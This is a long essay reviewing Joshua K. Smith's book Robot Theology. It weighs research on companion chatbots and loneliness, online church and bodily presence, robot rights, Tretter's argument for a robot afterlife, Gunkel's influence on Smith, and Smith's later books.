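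Reader asks whether some friendships with non-humans might be more reliable and secure than friendships with humans. In some respects they clearly are, since a chatbot answers at any hour and never loses patience. Christianity Today's *You Can't Truly Be Friends With AI* describes an Australian musician, depressed for decades, who said in 2023 that a Replika companion had saved his life. He took up the guitar again and bought clothes for the first time in years. He knew that nobody was on the other side of the screen, and he remained as isolated from other people as before. But the security of his companion depended on the company's plans for it. In February 2023 Replika's maker abruptly disabled erotic role-play, and many users grieved because their companions no longer seemed the same.

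Noreen Herzfeld doubts that reliability is the right standard. In *The Artifice of Intelligence*, Herzfeld (2023) takes four conditions for an authentic relationship from the Swiss theologian Karl Barth: look the other in the eye, speak to and hear the other, help the other, and do it gladly. A care robot with a camera, a voice and a lifting arm can manage some version of the first three. It can't do them gladly if emotion requires a body, as Herzfeld holds according to *Can AI Be Our Neighbor?*, Genealogies of Modernity's summary of an interview with her. But a robot has a body of some kind, so she would need to show what a living one adds.

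Her other argument would apply even to a machine with feelings. She says that living in a community should "wear the rough spots off of you", and that a companion who is always cheerful and says what we want to hear will not do that. Friedman (2022), in *Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots*, reaches a similar conclusion from ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through relationships of equality, reciprocity and solidarity. Both arguments imply that Reader's dependable friend is a worse friend for being so undemanding. That is a good reason for someone with a choice to prefer people, but a poor reason to take the app away from the musician. Friedman objects to robots that crowd out human relations, which leaves room for robots that supplement them, as Smith suggests.

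### Evidence from companion chatbots

In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Although the researchers had designed the chatbot to be an ideal source of support, it worked no better than the journal, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

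This result supports Smith's claim that a machine is no substitute for a person. It weakens his claim that a machine is a good supplement, because the students kept whatever friends they had and the chatbot helped them no more than writing a sentence in a diary did. But first-year students live among hundreds of potential friends. The experiment can't show what a chatbot does over several years for someone who is housebound and has nobody to text.

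*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, looked at whether chatbots displace people. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, those who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. The links were weak. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was only about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with people. Chatbot use and time with people were also measured in the same survey, so lonely people may have turned to chatbots. Smith probably has more reason to worry about how use changed over the year. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described using them for companionship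 rose from 173 to 217, so a chatbot that begins as a supplement to human company may not remain one.

Short-term use does not seem to do much damage. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants either chatted with Replika or played word games for three weeks. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

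### Presence without a body in the room

The students who felt less lonely in Li's experiment were exchanging texts, so a person can evidently do some good without being in the room. Smith defends a similar idea in chapter 7. He argues that Christians have been so hostile to disembodiment that they have ended up in an "unholy alliance" with physicalism, the view that only physical things exist (page 121 in Reader's account). Someone who says that a pastor on a screen isn't really there seems to assume that presence depends on where the body is. Smith thinks this conflicts with the Bible, where presence involves more than biological material (page 123). Paul, for example, told the Corinthians that he was absent in body but present in spirit. Smith therefore wants churches to accept a "qualified disembodied presence".

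The charge of physicalism is unfair to many of the Christians it is aimed at. Christianity Today's *AI Can Preach and Sing. So Why Can’t It Worship God?* draws on the Catholic theologian Edward Kilmartin, who holds that a human being is an embodied spirit. On this view, the spirit always reaches the world through the body, so a Christian can insist on the body because she believes in the spirit. Herzfeld's argument for the importance of embodiment isn't physicalist either, since it rests on the incarnation, the doctrine that God became human in Jesus. God's ability to be present without a body doesn't help Smith's case, because humans may not share that ability.

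Smith could defend online ministry without calling it disembodied. A pastor on a video call has a body, and the call transmits her face and voice. It can't transmit her touch or the bread and wine, so it is less than a visit, but it is still contact with a person. Reader's review opens with a good test of this. During the Platinum Jubilee in June 2022, the elderly Queen appeared to the crowds on screens, and Reader wonders whether a robot or avatar would have sufficed. The screens showed the Queen herself, whereas an autonomous robot would have shown only a likeness. The case for online church therefore does not extend to robot ministers.

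Reader objects that interpreting the experience of the pandemic only through the Bible puts the debate in a "straitjacket", and he wants the debate to cover the environmental consequences of disembodiment too. He is right that Smith needs other sources. The biblical writers knew about letters and messengers, but we would have to ask widows whether a video call comforts them as much as a visit. A Christian pastor may still learn from the Bible why she ought to contact the widow at all, which she could not learn from a survey.

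Smith told U.S. Catholic that online church is always a supplement and that nobody argues for a purely online one. In fact, some congregations meet only online. "Supplement" is also the wrong word for some people, because someone who can't get to the building or can't bear to be in it may have no other church to supplement. *The Corpus (Google Meet)-sticum*, from St Edward's Cambridge, expresses hatred of online church after two years of it, yet calls it critical that it continue, because people whom churches had often overlooked spoke up for its value. Smith has some sympathy with such people. The notes to theFormed.life's podcast interview *The Role of AI in Modern Ministry* record a discussion of how church design can be hard on introverted and autistic people.

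Religious communities are already experimenting with machines. Stano writes in *Dis- and Re-Embodiment in Religious Practices* that the robot monk Xian'er has been at the Longquan Monastery in Beijing since 2015. The Social Science Research Council describes a small Polish chapel, opened in October 2024, where visitors can ask a ChatGPT-based guide to recite prayers and answer questions about the faith. Smith is more cautious. He suggests using AI for prayer templates and Bible translation, and would like it used for mental health and spiritual growth the way people use therapy dogs. He does not think robots will ever replace clergy.

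He also observes that people trust robots, and that talking to one "takes off that layer of vulnerability". But as with the care robot, the maker may be listening, whereas a pastor is bound to keep a secret. A machine also can't be held accountable for bad advice. In 2024 the creators of an AI "priest" defrocked it after it taught that people could use Gatorade for baptisms, but losing the title was no punishment for software. The columnist Russell Moore cites the episode as a sign that the church is not ready for AI.

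Much pastoral care involves little advice. When a pastor drives across the county at two in the morning to sit with a dying man, the family may forget everything she said, but they will remember that she came, because she gave up a night's sleep when she could have stayed in bed. A pastor who stays on the phone until dawn gives them much the same thing. A robot at the bedside could hold the man's hand, which the pastor on the phone can't do, but it would have given up nothing to be there.

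## Reviews, readers and Smith's later work

Smith covers seven large subjects in a short book, ending with pastoral ministry. Wentz, who reviewed it for the Englewood Review of Books, a publication for Christian readers, admired its range and found it hard to imagine a better one-volume introduction, particularly from a Christian standpoint. But he called the book "astonishingly short" and considered its brevity its "greatest shortcoming". By his count, it has about 130 pages, fewer than 20 for each chapter. He expected readers who already knew the subject to get more from the footnotes than from the chapters, and he called the bibliography a gold mine.

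Reader was less enthusiastic in his June 2022 review. He agreed that Smith was asking crucial questions, but he wanted "a more robustly philosophical perspective". He also saw a danger of "biblical imperialism", by which he meant putting all technology under a theological banner.

Two academic journals also reviewed the book. Cindy Friedman, who drew on ubuntu to criticize humanoid companions, reviewed it in the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies in July 2022. The theologian Max Tretter later reviewed it in Theology and Science (Tretter, 2023). Friedman's review appeared in a journal of technology ethics, so the book reached some of the ethicists Smith wanted to interest in religion.

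### Reader's alternative

Wentz wanted more detail from the book, whereas Reader recommends a different theory, new materialism, which is the subject of his own *Theology and New Materialism* (2017). New materialists reject the idea that matter is passive. They think that objects as well as people help to cause events, so agency is distributed across humans and things. If a delivery robot trapped a man in a wheelchair on a narrow sidewalk, a new materialist would examine the robot, its software, the operator's delivery schedule and the width of the sidewalk together, and would not expect to find a single culprit.

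Smith complains that most robot ethics assumes a mechanical world with no room for anything nonmaterial or supernatural (page 37), and Reader also rejects the view that science will settle these questions by studying matter. But Smith could not simply adopt Reader's theory, because it changes how people think about matter, which does not by itself make room for God.

Distributing agency between people and machines could also make companies harder to blame. Singler told Follows about gig workers, such as Lyft drivers, who get a run of good fares and say they have been "blessed by the algorithm". A company designed that algorithm to make a profit, and drivers who thank the software may forget the company. Anyone who distributes agency between people and machines needs a way to avoid overlooking the company's role.

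If Reader wants Smith to adopt a particular theory, his demand is unfair to an introduction for pastors. A chapter on distributed agency would give little help to a pastor whose parishioner is thinking of buying a care robot, and Reader himself reports that Smith's stated aim was to lay out some of the territory. Reader has a better case if he means that Smith should have explained how his ideas fit together. In chapter 2, Smith says that right and wrong depend on standards set by God, and in chapter 3 he describes a kind of personhood that depends on relationships. If a lonely man treats his chatbot as his wife, the relationship may make it a person of some kind in his story, while God's standards may condemn the arrangement. Smith could have explained in a paragraph which consideration comes first.

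### Readers in the churches

The book's endorsements are weaker evidence than the reviews, because publishers print only praise. On NetGalley, a site where publishers offer advance copies to reviewers, the ethicist Brent Waters calls it a "much-needed book on a neglected topic". David O'Hara of Augustana University also says there is a serious lack of books about robots and theology. Scott Midson of the University of Manchester praises it as a wide-ranging and well-researched survey. Midson had published a paper on robots and the image of God in 2013, so the topic was less neglected than Waters suggests. Only five NetGalley members rated the book.

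Most of the people who talked to Smith about the book were Christians. Will Rose, a pastor, interviewed him for Systematic Geekology's *How does our theology prepare us for an age of robots?* (2022), which two podcasts produced jointly with a Lutheran church in North Carolina. One question was whether it matters how people treat Alexa. Sprinkle advertised his episode by asking whether it is okay to punch a robot in the face. In July 2023, the Catholic magazine U.S. Catholic gave Smith, a Southern Baptist, five pages. The secular press took much less notice, and Follows, a futurist, was unusual in interviewing him for an audience outside the churches.

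These hosts were mostly curious about conduct, which suits Smith's argument from injury better than his proposal for legal rights. He found the legal side hard to explain, and told Follows that robot rights are "so discombobulating for a lot of people", partly because some people in his own church were unsure how rights work at all. He explained data collection better, using an example from home. He asked whether parents would let a stranger sit outside their house and watch the children to email them a Christmas list, and added that some toys already do this.

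Truth Over Tribe's *Robot Theology with Joshua K. Smith*, another Christian podcast, introduced his view with the line "Every human is a person, but not every person is a human," which summarizes it well. On this view, a newborn or a man with advanced dementia counts as a person without having to pass a test. Companies and rivers, and perhaps robots, can also be persons, but without the same standing as the newborn.

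### An afterlife for robots

Tretter has since cited the book in arguing that Christians should expect robots to have an afterlife. He takes his idea of an afterlife from the German theologian Wilfried Härle, who describes a state in which God overcomes the flaws of earthly life and every creature can fulfill its purpose without hindrance. In Romans 8, Paul writes that the whole creation groans and hopes for redemption, and his Greek word for creation covers everything that exists. Tretter argues that robots belong to creation too, because people only rearrange materials that God made. A Christian who expects God to redeem all of creation would therefore be inconsistent to leave robots out. Like Smith's case for protecting robots, this argument does not depend on whether they are conscious.

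Tretter takes his examples of such an afterlife from television. In "Zima Blue", an episode of *Love, Death & Robots*, a famous robot artist removes its upgrades and goes back to cleaning swimming pool tiles, the job it was built for. In *Futurama*, well-behaved robots go to a Robot Heaven, where they can do as they like. He thinks the first example suits a simple factory robot and the second a highly complex social one.

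Tretter accepts that his argument also gives stones, tools and weapons a future with God, and he cites Micah's prophecy that people will beat their swords into plowshares. But if a toaster has the same prospects as a social robot, the argument gives nobody a reason to treat the robot better. Paul's words would also come true if God renewed the robot's metal and silicon without preserving that particular robot. Tretter replies that God might then redeem only some humans too, but Christians have other grounds for expecting the resurrection of individual people, including Paul's letters to the Corinthians.

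Smith's book plays a small part in this discussion. Tretter cites it for the idea that robots at least share in human sin. Smith told Follows something similar. He said that everything people build comes out of a fallen world, and that polishing it and putting it "in a nice plastic package" doesn't make it perfect. He drew on his own experience, saying that for every robot he has working, he probably has ten that don't.

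Tretter also names Smith's work among the theology that could extend attention beyond humans, whereas Reader finds the book still too centered on them. Smith gave Tretter's view some support when he told Follows that the Hebrew Scriptures make him a steward of the world, not its conqueror, and that AI and robots can be part of what he helps to flourish. But Reader is right about Smith's argument for robot rights, because he says these rights would be "for the benefit of humans".

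### Gunkel's influence

Smith takes much of his approach to robot rights from David Gunkel. He told Follows that he was very close to Gunkel's argument, although the two disagreed a lot about philosophy. In 2023 he reviewed Gunkel's latest book, *Person, Thing, Robot*, for the journal that had published Friedman's review of Smith's book (Smith, 2023). In it, he describes what he admires in Gunkel and offers little disagreement.

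According to Smith, Gunkel finds that both sides of the robot rights debate assume that moral standing depends on properties. Critics say that machines will never have the properties that make something a person, and advocates say that they eventually will. Gunkel wants to take apart the division of the world into persons and things, without promising a replacement. Smith's refusal to make consciousness a condition for protecting robots fits this approach. So does his definition of a person as a character in a story, since he notes in the review that the Latin *persona* meant a character or role.

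Gunkel also has a better argument about slavery than Smith's. Some writers would adapt Greek and Roman slave law to robots. Gunkel objects that this treats one culture's institution as a model for everyone and risks repeating the injuries of colonialism. His objection doesn't require that robots resemble enslaved people, so it avoids the main weakness of Smith's comparison. It leaves open whether robots may be property, because a legislature can regulate a machine's owner without relying on Roman law.

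Smith writes of Gunkel that "there is no better voice to heed" on AI and robots. His only stated concern is that Western thinkers struggle to examine their own ideas about persons, which is hardly a criticism of Gunkel. He also says that, as a theologian, he always looks for more interaction between moral philosophy and theology, but he could have supplied some himself. He praises Gunkel for attacking binary thinking, yet he believes that only humans have natural rights because God made them in his image. That division is as firm as any Gunkel wants to dissolve. Perhaps Smith would say that God drew the line between human and nonhuman, while the line between person and thing is only a legal custom. That would be a reasonable answer, but Gunkel would surely ask how Smith can tell which lines God drew.

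Smith and Gunkel have praised each other's work. Gunkel endorsed *Robot Theology* in 2022 and Smith's next book on theology and AI in 2026. Such mutual praise is common in a small field, but readers can learn little from it about how either man's work looks to people who disagree with it.

### From robots to remix

*Violent Tech* (Smith, 2023) returns to the subject of Smith's military service and covers video games, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and just war theory, which concerns when and how it is right to fight. According to Kirkus Reviews, his 2021 book had suggested that AI might "minimize collateral damage" in war. He seems to have become more skeptical, since the new book has a chapter called "DARPA and Death Machines: A Love Story" and a conclusion called "Guns to Gardens", an apparent echo of Micah's swords and plowshares. His sources had changed too. In an endorsement,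 the Christian ethicist Kate Ott says he brings in feminist and womanist theologians (womanist theology starts from the experience of Black women).

A year later, in a handbook chapter called *About Faith, Technology, and the Ethics of AI*, Smith argued that any discussion of ethical AI needs communities of faith. In *Robot Theology* he had criticized Christians for staying out of the subject. Here he partly blames them for the problem, because Christian thinking about technology encouraged scientific discovery but also contributed to an "over-realized vision of technology". The phrase resembles a theological term for people who think God's promised future has already arrived. If Smith is right about this history, Christians have a duty to help, but that doesn't mean they would be good at it. He still values AI as a mirror in which people can see their assumptions about themselves, much as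 he earlier called robots a new medium for old questions.

By October 2024, Smith was a cybersecurity analyst and former pastor who questioned traditional doctrines, according to the description of the podcast episode *Robot Theology (with Joshua K. Smith)* (2024).

His latest book, *AI for Christian Theology* (Smith, 2026), is also short, at 142 pages. The endorsements, again publisher's material, suggest some continuity. Eve Poole, who wrote *Robot Souls*, refers to the "relational vocation of imago dei", which is close to Smith's earlier view that the image of God is a job and not a set of abilities. The chapters still run from Genesis and the Fall to the last things, and one of them, "Incarnation in a Disembodied Age: The Flesh Shall Stream", returns to the question of bodily presence.

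No chapter title in *AI for Christian Theology* contains the word "robot", "rights" or "personhood", though the chapter on "Cyborgs, Care, and Christological Kinship" may cover some of the same ground. Smith also seems to relate theology to technology differently. In 2022, he gave Christians four tests for judging a machine. According to the publisher's description, the new book presents Christianity as a tradition that has always reimagined itself, and treats AI as an occasion to do so again. It embraces hybridity, resists binaries and draws on "posthuman theology", which questions the special place of human beings. The appendix is titled "A Remix Manifesto for AI and the Church".

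Reader would probably welcome much of this. He had asked in 2022 for new concepts and for less separation between humans and machines, and biblical imperialism would be an odd charge against an author who wants to remix the tradition. Southern Baptist pastors may find it harder to accept. Smith's first test is whether a technology conflicts with God's moral law, which is difficult to judge if the technology is also a reason to reinterpret that law.

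Smith can reply that Christians have sometimes needed to reinterpret Scripture. The people who quoted Leviticus to stop him from dating Black girls were defending a reading they had inherited, and they should have given it up. But he could show from the text itself that they were wrong, since the verse is about livestock, seed and cloth. A remix needs a similar standard so that people can tell corrections from mistakes.
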